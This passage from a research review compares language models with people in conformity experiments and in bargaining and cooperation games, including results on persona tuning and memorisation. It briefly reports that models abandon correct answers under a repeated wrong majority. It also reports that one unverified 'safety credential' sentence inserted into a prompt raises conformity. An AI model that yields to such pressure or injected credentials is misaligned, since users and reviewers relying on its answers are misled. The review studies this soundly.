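| The wrong answer six times, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named people in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the apparent conformity occurred without a group. Numbered people persuaded the models less than the bare sentence did, and the expert panel added only 12.9 points. The panel added just 2.1 points when the models had to answer in their own words without seeing the options.

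The control prompt has no group and hardly resembles Asch's experiment, so memory of the published result is an unlikely explanation for the 66.5%.

The models are small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and all date from 2024. They were also unstable, since 25.7% of their correct answers became wrong even when the inserted text repeated the correct answer six times. Some of the changes in the main condition may therefore reflect a general tendency to change answers rather than the influence of the repeated answer. That tendency can't explain all of them, though, because only 15.2% of correct answers changed when the text repeated an option that didn't exist.

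Bellina and colleagues did not include a condition without speakers, so repetition could explain much of the rise in their picture test. It can't explain all of it, because the models conformed more when the same replies came from scientists or judges than when they came from children.

### Words the model already finds plausible

All of these models are now behind the best ones. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They replaced the lines with filling in a missing word, a task close to what language models learn in training.

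One sentence contained the phrase "______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model filled the blank 100 times, and GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word was "relentless". The researchers then collected other words the model had written at least five times. They also had another model generate words that fitted the blank but the tested model had never written, at three distances in meaning from its most frequent word.

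Next came multiple-choice questions. Each offered two of these words and two unrelated fillers, first without any other answers and then with the answers of up to ten invented participants. The participants all chose whichever of the two words the model had picked less often alone. The conformity shift is the increase in how often the model chose that word. These are the averages over all six models with ten participants:

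| The two words | Conformity shift |
|---|---|
| Favourite word and another word the model often wrote | 49 points |
| Favourite and an unwritten word close in meaning | 30 points |
| Favourite and an unwritten word of medium distance | 24 points |
| Favourite and an unwritten word far in meaning | 0 points |
| Unwritten close word and unwritten medium word | 43 points |

The 49-point shift varied widely between models, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But no model shifted by more than two points on average in any type of question that involved a far word.

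Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare shifts towards words the model had already written to informational influence, and shifts towards unwritten words to normative influence. The second comparison doesn't fit well, because a word can be acceptable even if a model never writes it in 100 attempts. The far word is the closest equivalent of Asch's wrong line, and the models did not conform to it.

The task also differs from Asch's because most of these choices have no single correct answer, so a model that switches from its preferred word to a near-synonym hasn't made an error. The experiment shows that current models are open to suggestion on matters of taste, but it is weaker evidence of whether they abandon correct answers.

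### Are other people's answers evidence?

Models may treat other people's answers as evidence, which would explain many of these results. That evidence would influence a model's answer when an alternative is already plausible, but have little effect when the answer is obvious.

In probability theory, *n* independent reports multiply the initial odds of an alternative by *L*ⁿ, where *L* is the strength of one report. Suppose a model chooses an alternative 20% of the time when alone, so the odds are 1 to 4. If each report triples the odds, two reports raise them to 9 to 4, and the model chooses the alternative 69% of the time. For an alternative that starts at one in a million, the same two reports would raise the chance to about nine in a million, a change too small to notice.

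The fill-in-the-blank test showed this pattern. The shift also levelled off between five and ten participants. This makes sense if the participants may have copied one another or relied on the same source, since later reports would then add little.

Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 57 school and university subjects and found that they conformed more in subjects they knew less well, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of hard reasoning problems. Models conformed more with larger majorities and longer interactions. Among Alibaba's Qwen2 models, the share of independent answers rose from 19.6% at 7 billion parameters to 57.6% at 72 billion. Larger models solve more problems, so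 they should rely less on others' answers.

The results without a speaker fit this explanation less well. In a smaller experiment with two models, Hu and Qu varied how many times the bare wrong answer appeared. One copy changed 91.6% of correct answers and six copies changed 74.7%, although more evidence should have had a larger effect. Adding distinct named speakers did increase the effect, but only from 51.3% with one speaker to 62.7% with six.

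The same two models also changed 52% of their correct answers when the text attributed the wrong answer to an unrelated random string, which is no evidence that the answer is right. They changed 97% when the wrong answer appeared without a source, so they took some account of where the answer came from.

Even when models initially gave the correct option a probability above 99%, between 52% and 70% of their answers became wrong after the repeated text. If the six reports were independent, each would only have to slightly more than double the odds of the alternative to raise its probability from 1% to 50%. But a model that treats six identical lines as six independent reports is weighing evidence badly.

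The fill-in-the-blank test had no condition without speakers, so it can't show whether the effect comes from respect for other people's judgement or from seeing the word several times in the prompt. Either could multiply the odds of a word, and any influence that does so would have a large effect on plausible words and almost none on implausible ones. Running the test again with the answers but without the participants would help to separate the two explanations.

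The explanation therefore roughly describes when current models conform, but doesn't account for why. Models yielded little on obvious questions in Bose's unnamed line test and with the far words. The picture test and the small models in Hu and Qu's study show that this isn't a general rule, and that a model can still conform on a question it solves alone, even with high confidence.

### What one ally does

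If models count answers as evidence, a single ally among seven peers should make only a modest difference, because it changes the vote from 7–0 to 6–1. People respond much more strongly to an ally, apparently because it shows them that dissent is acceptable, whatever the count.

Soffer and colleagues found that one correct ally did not reduce conformity on average. Their 12 models answered nine sets of questions, including the line task, and followed a unanimous wrong majority in 13.3% of the cases they had solved alone. With one correct ally, the rate was 14.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Five of the models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more with an ally than without one.

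With one ally, the models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed only slightly less, from 7.1% to 6.0% on average, and their conformity kept falling with each further ally. The smaller models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the correct answers approached or formed a majority. Both patterns look more like a response to the number of correct answers than like the relief a person gets from having an ally.

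The picture test comes closer to the human result. Qwen2.5-32B conformed much less when 20% of the replies were correct, and hardly at all when the replies were evenly split. But 20% of ten replies is two allies, so this isn't quite the same as the human test. A model that simply counted replies would also hardly conform at an even split.

The 13.3% average and the lack of an ally effect make these models poor stand-ins for people in Asch's experiment. The lack of an ally effect is also evidence against a shared mechanism, because human conformity nearly disappears when the person has an ally.

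### Public votes on questions with no right answer

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested conformity on a question with no correct answer, so the model couldn't be conforming because it took the others' choices as evidence of the correct one. In the scenario, 20 meeting participants vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gave the model a private preference, such as the apple, and then reported that several others preferred the banana. The conformity rate is the share of votes for the others' choice. They ran each condition 120 times and averaged the results with the two fruits swapped.

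They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and two Llama-3.1 models, and changed one statement at a time:

- **Public vote:** Four of the six models conformed more when others could see their vote than when the ballot was secret.
- **Later evaluation:** Five conformed more when the prompt said that the vote would count in a performance review.
- **Continuing relationship:** Four conformed more when they would go on working with the same people.

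GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public vote alone but reacted strongly to the performance review. Llama-3.1-70B already conformed every time in a public vote, so a continuing relationship could not raise its conformity rate. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did not react to any of the changes.

It is reasonable to consider other people's tastes when choosing a decoration for a shared room, so some conformity is simply considerate. But their tastes are the same whether the ballot is public or secret, so the difference in conformity between the two is evidence of something like normative conformity. The explanation based on evidence can't account for that difference.

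Each condition used only one statement, though, so the wording may explain some of the difference. The mention of a performance review may also signal that agreement is expected. The same is true for people, but in a real meeting their jobs are also at stake.

To avoid depending on a single wording, Bellina and colleagues used 100 different wordings in their picture test to tell the models whether others would see their answers. Most models conformed more in public, and for Gemma-3-27B the difference was almost 20 points. Qwen2.5-32B, which they used for most of their detailed results, showed no significant difference. An audience can thus also increase conformity on questions with a correct answer, but its effect is usually much smaller than that of the majority's wrong answers.

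Bito and colleagues also looked for separate mechanisms inside Llama-3.1-70B. They recorded how its internal activity changed when the vote became public, and how it changed when the other participants knew more about the room because they had seen it. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. But the two prompts were also worded differently, which would produce different activity even if the model conformed for the same reason in both cases. Comparing two differently worded statements about a public vote would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

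### Following other models or other people

People conform more to a wrong majority from their own group. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and others in which conformity was 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group. Soffer and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models by adding one sentence about group membership to the prompt and a label to each peer's answer.

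| Groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| People in the 1990 study | 58% | 8% |

Without any labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time and people 32%. The effect has the same direction in models as in people, but the increase for the model's own group is far smaller and is not statistically significant for model families.

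The colour labels are the most revealing case because they have nothing to do with being right, so a model that used answers only as evidence would have ignored them. Yet assigning models to Group Blue or Group Green reduced their conformity to the other group by about nine points. Swapping the colours gave almost the same result, so a preference for blue doesn't explain the effect.

It is less clear whether models trust other models more than they trust people. In this experiment, they followed AI assistants more often (17.4%) than humans (11.8%). The rate for humans did not differ significantly from the 13.3% without labels, perhaps because the models assumed that unlabelled participants were human. But in the picture test, models conformed less to "chatbots" than to ordinary participants. Bajaj and Tiganj, in a 2026 paper cited by Hu and Qu, also conclude that human experts influence language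 models more than other language models do.

These findings may not contradict each other, because the labels differ in more than one way. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant and that some of the others were AI assistants "like you", which stresses what they have in common. The labels "chatbots" and "expert" suggest how reliable the source is, with "chatbots" implying less reliability and "expert" more. To isolate the difference between people and machines, an experiment would have to vary shared identity and apparent competence separately.

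Labels about safety provide a partial test of whether peers' apparent competence affects conformity. When the peers in the wrong majority had a safety credential and the prompt said nothing about the model's own status, conformity rose to 19.6%. When they lacked the credential, it fell to 6.2%. The credential was a single unverified sentence that had no bearing on the questions, so anyone who can add such a sentence to an agent's prompt could make a wrong answer more persuasive.

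A correct ally could also increase conformity when it was labeled as a member of another group. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the only correct answer came from the other group, conformity was 21.4%, compared with 16.7% without an ally. Conformity was 20% when six AI assistants were wrong and one human was right. A human reviewer who objects to an error that several AI reviewers have approved could be in a similar position, although the human in this experiment gave only a letter and no reasons.

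Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to the unlabelled majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups. The gap between the two colour groups, for example, shrank from 12 points to three. Limiting reasoning, as companies sometimes do to save money, would therefore restore most of the influence of group labels on models like these.

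## Bargaining and one-shot games: ultimatum, dictator, trust and 11–20

People often turn down the most profitable choice in bargaining games, much as participants who conform in the line test give up the correct answer. Bargaining games have no correct answer, but economists have measured how often and how far people depart from the most profitable choice, so the human benchmarks are unusually precise.

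### Selfish play and human play

In the ultimatum game, a responder who cares only about money accepts any offer above zero, because rejecting it pays nothing. A proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. But people offer about 40% of the money on average and reject about 16% of offers.

An offer of 40% in the ultimatum game could come from generosity or from fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that fear because the second player cannot refuse. A selfish dictator gives nothing, while people give about 28% on average. In a meta-analysis that *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) uses as a benchmark, 36% of people gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything.

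In the trust game, an investor sends part of a budget to a second player, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player returns as much of it as they like. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a selfish investor sends nothing, and both miss the gain from the tripling. People send about 50% and return about 37% of the available amount.

The 11–20 game tests how far players think ahead. Two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra points. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects a request of 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps.

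The game has no equilibrium in which both players make fixed requests, because at least one of them could always do better by changing theirs. In the equilibrium for selfish players, both choose at random, with probabilities that make every request they use worth 20 points on average. Asking for 19 earns 19 points plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. By the same reasoning, the chance of 19 must be 10%, and so on down to 15. The table compares this equilibrium with the choices of 108 students in Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein's original study, as reported in *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025).

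| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Students | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |

The students' most common request, 17, was also the most profitable against other students. It earned 17 points plus a 30% chance of 20 more, or 23 on average.

### A result that everyone has read about

A model can look human in the ultimatum game by reproducing just two findings, that people offer around 40% of the sum and that they reject very low offers. Both appear in almost every account of the game, which became famous because people depart from selfish play. Each player also makes only one decision, often about a round sum such as $10 or 100 points, so a model can answer with a memorized number.

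When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models about their choices in this game, most cited the literature. The human-like acceptance curve in the first Turing Experiments may therefore also be partly due to memorization.

People reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often when they feel sad or disgusted, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found the same shift in most models after artificially inducing these emotions. The paper suggests that the consistency may reflect how widely researchers have studied the game.

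### Locating the acceptance threshold

SILICA's modified ultimatum game, where a rejection earns 40 points, can show whether a model is calculating or remembering only when the offer is between 30 and 40 points. When Bin Tareaf had models respond to offers from copies of themselves, seven of the nine models never received an offer in that range. Using a fixed schedule of nine offers solved this problem.

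A responder who wants as many points as possible should reject an offer of 37, because rejecting it earns 3 more points. A responder who has only learned that people turn down less than about a third of the sum would accept it. Offers of 30 and 45 would not reveal this difference, because both responders would reject 30 and accept 45.

The table shows how five imaginary responders would play the changed game.

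| Responder | Offer of 30 | Offer of 37 | Offer of 45 | Rejections over all nine offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises points | reject | reject | accept | 67% |
| Remembers a boundary of 30 | reject | accept | accept | 44% |
| Ignores the offer and rejects two times in three | varies | varies | varies | 67% |
| Accepts everything | accept | accept | accept | 0% |
| Rejects everything | reject | reject | reject | 100% |

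An average rejection rate of 67% could come from a responder that follows the payoffs perfectly or from one that ignores the offer. Counting the decisions that fit the payoffs doesn't fully distinguish the responders either. An offer of 40 pays the same whether it is accepted or rejected, which leaves eight offers where the choice matters. The responder with the remembered boundary gets six of them right, and so does the one that rejects everything. To tell a preference from a remembered boundary or a lack of response, a researcher has to check whether the model has a threshold and whether that threshold changes with the payoffs.

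Only R1-Distill, the reasoning model, placed its threshold correctly. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-14B moved its threshold part of the way, from 25 to 33. Qwen2.5-7B moved from 33 to 40, which Bin Tareaf also counts as falling short, although the responder loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40.

Two models moved their thresholds in the wrong direction, and three didn't move them. Another three had no threshold in the changed game. One of these, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejection would have earned it 40.

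Qwen3-32B had no acceptance threshold in the ordinary game but had one at 30 in the changed game. It accepted offers of 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have. Bin Tareaf considers this the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because people also start to reject offers at about that level.

Mild generosity could produce the same boundary. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, a responder that accepts 37 gives up 3 points and the proposer gains 63. A responder that values each of the proposer's points at 0.12 of its own would value an offer of 30 at 30 + 0.12 × 70 = 38.4 points, less than the 40 it gets for rejecting, and an offer of 33 at 33 + 0.12 × 67 ≈ 41. Raising the rejection payoff to 60 points would distinguish the two explanations, because a responder using a remembered boundary would still start accepting near 30, while a generous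 one would start near 55.

### Requests in the 11–20 game

The 11–20 game is much less famous, which is why Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose it for *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*. They asked eight models to reproduce its instructions, 100 times each, and the models almost never could. The same models were right 75% to 100% of the time about the beauty contest, an older game that tests the same kind of reasoning. A model could still have learned the 11–20 result without being able to reproduce the instructions, but the difference suggests that contamination is a smaller problem with the 11–20 game.

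Gao and colleagues had each model play the game 1,000 times between February and April 2024. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all now old. The advanced models other than GPT-3.5 mostly chose 19 or 20, and no model's distribution matched the students'. Some of the difference arose because models got the rules wrong. Two Claude 3 models, for instance, sometimes gave explanations in which the bonus went to the player who asked for one point more.

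Several standard remedies failed to make the models' answers match the students'. Giving the models the demographic profiles of 143 Americans did not make their answers more varied. When the prompt contained sample answers, the models mostly copied them. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to the original paper brought them closer to the students, but the difference remained significant. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the students' choices and reasons was statistically indistinguishable from them. That version had seen the answers, so we can infer little from its success about other games.

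In SILICA, larger models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family matched the students' choices more closely. The match is measured by a distance score, where lower means closer. Scores for fixed requests, calculated from the students' choices, provide a comparison.

| Model | Score | A fixed request for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.637 | Always 11 would score 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | Always 12 would score 0.576 |
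| Qwen3-14B | 0.218 | Always 19 would score 0.224 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.062 | Always 17 would score 0.149 |

The two smallest models' poor scores fit requests of 11 or 12. Those requests would take eight or nine steps of reasoning, but more plausibly the models did not reason in steps at all. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about the same as a model that always requests 19, the pattern Gao and colleagues had found in older models. Only Qwen3-32B scored better than any fixed request could, so it must have reproduced some of the variation among the students.

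That match is fragile. When Bin Tareaf changed what the agents were told or how they ran, the share of Qwen3-32B's requests for 17 varied by 44 percentage points, although each set-up had only two runs of 50 games. It is also harder than it was in early 2024 to rule out that models are recalling the human result, because Gao and colleagues' paper has since drawn attention to it.

Even larger models might not match people more closely. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that larger models reason more steps ahead and that, beyond some scale, their play moves away from human behaviour and towards the equilibrium. If this holds for the 11–20 game, models may produce a human-looking distribution only at an intermediate stage as they improve.

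### Are newer models more selfish?

Better reasoning could also make models more selfish, since the selfish solution to a bargaining game is easy to derive. Results from the small SILICA models are inconclusive. Their average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60%, and none of the twelve models matched people's giving in the dictator game. R1-Distill, the reasoning model, made the lowest offers.

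*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten larger models as proposers and dictators. It copied a 2011 ultimatum study from villages in northeast India, where the sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came close to the selfish prediction. As a dictator, it almost always gave nothing. Its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee, though it often offered more, and in its written reasoning, it considered how little it could offer without being turned down. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered more on average than the Indian participants. That benchmark is lower than usual because the original instructions were worded to draw low offers. The models received the same wording, so it may have influenced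 them less.

People typically offer more in the ultimatum game than they give as dictators, since a rejection would cost them money. Five of the ten models did the same, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other five, including Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. Neither fairness nor strategy explains this, since a rule such as "always share equally" would produce equal amounts in both games, and a strategic player would not offer less to someone who can reject the offer. The Indian proposers offered a smaller share as the sum grew, but only one model, the old Gemini 1.5 Pro, consistently did so too.

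*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found large differences between developers. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. On a trust index from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66, while people score about 0.5. Most of these games ran for ten rounds, which gave the models a reason to build a reputation. Players in a one-shot game have no such reason. The frontier models played only one trial in each condition.

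Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any of these models, leaned towards selfish play when Park and colleagues had it imitate particular Americans in economic games. That doesn't contradict Affonso's results for earlier Claude models, because a model may bargain generously by default and still predict that other people will be selfish. Together, the results don't show that models become more selfish as they improve.

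### Personas and human variety

Ma tested whether persona traits affect agents' generosity as they affect people's. Each of ten models from 2024 played 10,000 dictator games. In every game, the agent had a random age, sex, income, personality type and other traits, and the recipient was a friend, a stranger or a stranger the agent would meet afterwards. Ma added DeepSeek-R1-70B as a check.

Even with varied personas, most models' gifts clustered at nothing and half. Ma then compared the direction of each factor's effect with human studies, which agree on a direction for 12 of the 14 factors. Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-R1-70B matched the human direction on ten of those 12, but GPT-4o matched it on only two. Most of the others had no significant effect on GPT-4o's giving, even with more than 9,500 usable games.

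The situation influenced giving more consistently than the persona did. Nine of the eleven models gave more to a stranger they would meet later, as people do. But Ma checked only the direction of each effect, so a model could match every direction and still give different amounts than people do.

Prompts that state a motive have much stronger effects. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games in late 2023 and early 2024 with no persona, a selfish persona or an unselfish one. The persona mattered more than the model or the version of the game. Every model with a selfish persona trusted less and returned less than people did, though none behaved as selfishly as theory predicts. A researcher could make the agents' average match almost any human benchmark between the selfish and unselfish results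 just by choosing the proportion of each persona.

A vaguer instruction to act like a human doesn't reliably help either. When Polachek and colleagues added one, most models raised their ultimatum offers, including some that had already offered more than the human participants did.

### Personas built from measured traits

Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, gave each of 1,000 agents the measured traits of a real person from an American survey with monetary incentives. The full persona had 21 measures, such as altruism, patience and willingness to punish, and a shorter one had six. The temperature was zero, so differences in the agents' answers came from their personas and the offers they saw, not from random sampling.

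In the ultimatum game, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted almost every offer above 20 coins out of 100 when they had no personas. With personas, acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does in people. Each model's better persona reduced the distance from human behaviour by 58% to 69% for responders, but only 14% to 33% for proposers. A responder can apply a dislike of unfairness directly to an offer, while a proposer also has to predict how someone else will react.

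The result is promising for the stand-in claim because the traits came from measurements. But some of the traits are close to the behaviour being tested. Giving an agent a strong tendency to punish unfairness is almost the same as telling it to reject low offers. The survey participants were also not the people who had played the ultimatum game, so Kitadai and colleagues could compare only the two groups' overall behaviour. Personas could match that overall behaviour while assigning the rejections to the wrong individuals. Park and colleagues, who had both kinds of data for the same people, found that even long interviews hardly improved predictions of a person's choices in games.

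### Tuning on one game and testing on others

Only changing the game shows whether a persona reproduces behaviour or just fits the answer. Manning and Horton give the example of people who offer $6 to $9 in a $20 dictator game. A prompt that tells a model to choose a number between 6 and 9 would match them, but it would make no sense in a $5 game. A prompt such as "You are self-interested but fair" might also match them, and it would apply to any sum. Splitting the $20 data into a training half and a test half can't distinguish these prompts, because both would pass.

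Manning and Horton therefore tuned agents on one game and tested them on others. Without special instructions, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 plays of the 11–20 game. They wrote ten personas, most of which described how many steps ahead the agent thinks, and searched for the mixture that best matched the students' choices. In that mixture, 47% of the agents varied between thinking one and three steps ahead, and 34% between zero and five. The rest mostly chose low numbers at random or took the safest amount.

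This mixture fitted the original game well, as expected after tuning. Variants in which people behave differently were a harder test. In one, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same, but 47% of students asked for 19, compared with 12% in the original game. An agent that had learned only to ask for 17 or 18 would not reproduce this change. The tuned mixture predicted people's choices in the variants better than plain GPT-4o did. Mixtures of historical figures, personality types or instructions to pick particular numbers could match one version but failed on others.

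Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 new games with different ranges, bonuses and payoffs, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as plain GPT-4o did. GPT-4o is a fairly weak baseline, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer leaves almost no probability for the others. The agents also gave people's choices 1.48 times as much probability as an established mathematical model of limited reasoning did. This result is more impressive because that model also spreads its predictions across different answers.

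This result is the best evidence that tuned personas can do more than reproduce the answers they were tuned to fit. Because the games were randomly sampled from a set of 883,320, the result holds on average across that set, but it can't be assumed to hold for other games, such as bargaining over several rounds.

The result supports the stand-in claim for one family of games but not the mechanism claim. The personas included an explanation of level-k reasoning and instructions on how many steps to take, so the agents' choices are not independent evidence that people reason this way. The tuning also moved GPT-4o away from its usual choice of 19, which a company would get if it deployed the model without those instructions.

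## Cooperation in repeated dilemmas and public goods

In the ultimatum and 11–20 games, each player makes a single decision. When a game repeats, players can react to one another, and people's behaviour changes in a characteristic way over the rounds. Agents that start like people can therefore behave very differently from them in later rounds.

### Two games with the same temptation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs in SILICA, in points:

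| Your choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get 1 point each instead of 3. A selfish player defects in a single game, but repetition can change this. Suppose another round follows each round with probability δ, and both players cooperate until one defects, then defect forever. Cooperating then earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average, while defecting now earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns at least as much when δ is 50% or more.

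This reasoning fails if the players know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, nobody can retaliate after round ten, so a selfish player defects in that round. Since cooperating in round nine can't change that, the player defects in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. This argument is called backward induction. People follow it only partly. Affonso cites human cooperation rates of about 37% in one-shot games and 10% to 20% in the last round of games with a known end.

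The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In SILICA, four players each have 20 points per round, and every point contributed to the common pot pays each player 0.4 points. A player who contributes *c* earns 20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributions). Suppose Ana contributes 20 points, Ben and Cleo 10 each, and Dan nothing. The pot holds 40 points and pays everyone 16. Ana ends the round with 16 points, Ben and Cleo with 26 each, and Dan with 36. Each player would have 32 points if all four had contributed everything, and 20 if nobody had contributed.

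People's contributions fall from about half of their points to about 15% by round ten. The usual explanation is conditional cooperation. Many people give more when others give more, but slightly less than the others do, so the average falls. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in a 2000 experiment that contributions rise if players can pay to take points away from one another after each round. SILICA uses this experiment as its benchmark for punishment.

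### A human start without the human decline

Eleven of the SILICA models completed enough public goods games to compare with people. Bin Tareaf found that eight of them matched the human contribution to within 10 percentage points in the first round, and none matched it in the last round.

The first-round matches are not very impressive, because half is an obvious amount to contribute. Qwen3-14B contributed half on average in both the first and the last round, with no measurable variation between runs. Qwen2.5-7B passed with 40%, at the edge of the margin.

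By the last round, seven models were contributing more than at the start. Gemma-2, for example, rose from 50% to 99%. Three models ended where they started. Only Qwen3-32B declined, from 15% to zero, and its initial contribution was already about as low as people's final contributions.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ten of the twelve models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%, so none fell within the human range of 20% to 50%. Cooperation declined over the rounds in three models. (These rates also depend on the persona and on the order in which the prompt lists the actions.)

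A simple program came much closer to human behavior than the language models did. Bin Tareaf ran an older rule-based model of conditional cooperation in the same public goods game, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%. Another program, which repeats choices that have earned it more, barely reduced its contributions in that game, but it cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, within the range that every language model missed.

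*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested whether contributions decline over repeated rounds, as they do among people, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and 360 combinations of settings. Human contributions in data from St. Gallen, Switzerland, fell by 0.91 points per round. The models' contributions rose on average at every size, and the steepest decline under any settings was 0.63 points per round.

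The largest model nevertheless seemed to respond appropriately to other players' contributions. When the prompt stated their average contribution, the model raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 points for each extra point, depending on the temperature, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. The paper concludes that the model can state a sensible response but does not revise its expectations as the game goes on.

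Another possible explanation is that agents react to others as humans do, but also give enough regardless of what others do to keep contributions steady or rising. Suppose every player starts at 10 points and then contributes *a* + 0.6*m*, where *a* is the amount they give regardless of others and *m* is what the others gave on average in the previous round. If *a* is 0, contributions fall to 6, then 3.6, then about 2.2. If *a* is 4, they stay at 10, and if *a* is 6, they rise towards 15. Models trained to follow instructions also made higher opening contributions than versions without that training, which fits this explanation.

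### Punishment that backfires

In SILICA's version with punishment, an agent can spend up to 10 points on each other player, and each point spent takes three from that player. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, by up to 53% of the budget. Some of the other models had little room to contribute more, as humans do when punishment is possible, because they already contributed nearly everything without it.

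The agents punished each other in a median of 97% of runs and spent a median of 2.5 points per agent per round doing so. At that rate, the average agent loses 10 points per round, 2.5 from punishing others and 7.5 from being punished. This is almost as much as the 12 points per player that a group gains by moving from no contributions to full contributions.

The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions (rank correlation −0.84). The two that never punished did not change their contributions. Bin Tareaf concludes that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people, but falling contributions could also have led to more punishment by giving agents more to punish. In the Qwen2.5 study, agents punished contributors, and the option to punish had no useful effect. If the SILICA agents also punished contributors, contributing less would be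 a reasonable response.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose whether to join a group that allows punishments and rewards. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in a 2006 experiment, and like people it almost always ended up in the group with sanctions. But people handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. Such agents would therefore be a poor guide to what happens if an institution allows only punishment. Reasoning models did not match people's contributions either, because they tended to contribute little and benefit from what others gave.

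### Defecting when cooperation pays more

Bin Tareaf also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in rounds one to nine, then defected in 32% of final rounds.

Three of the ten models tested defected in the final round, even though defecting could only lose them points. Neither greed nor fear of a defecting partner explains this. Of all the results on these two games, this one looks most like a learned script, since textbooks explain that players defect in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It affected only part of the models' behaviour, because they followed the new payoffs in the first nine rounds.

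In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) had models play 16 rounds of a dilemma against copies of themselves and against simple programs. In the ordinary version, mutual cooperation gave each player 4 points per round and mutual defection gave each 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated with their copies and earned 64 points. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 defected much more often, and their average scores ranged from 27 to 51.

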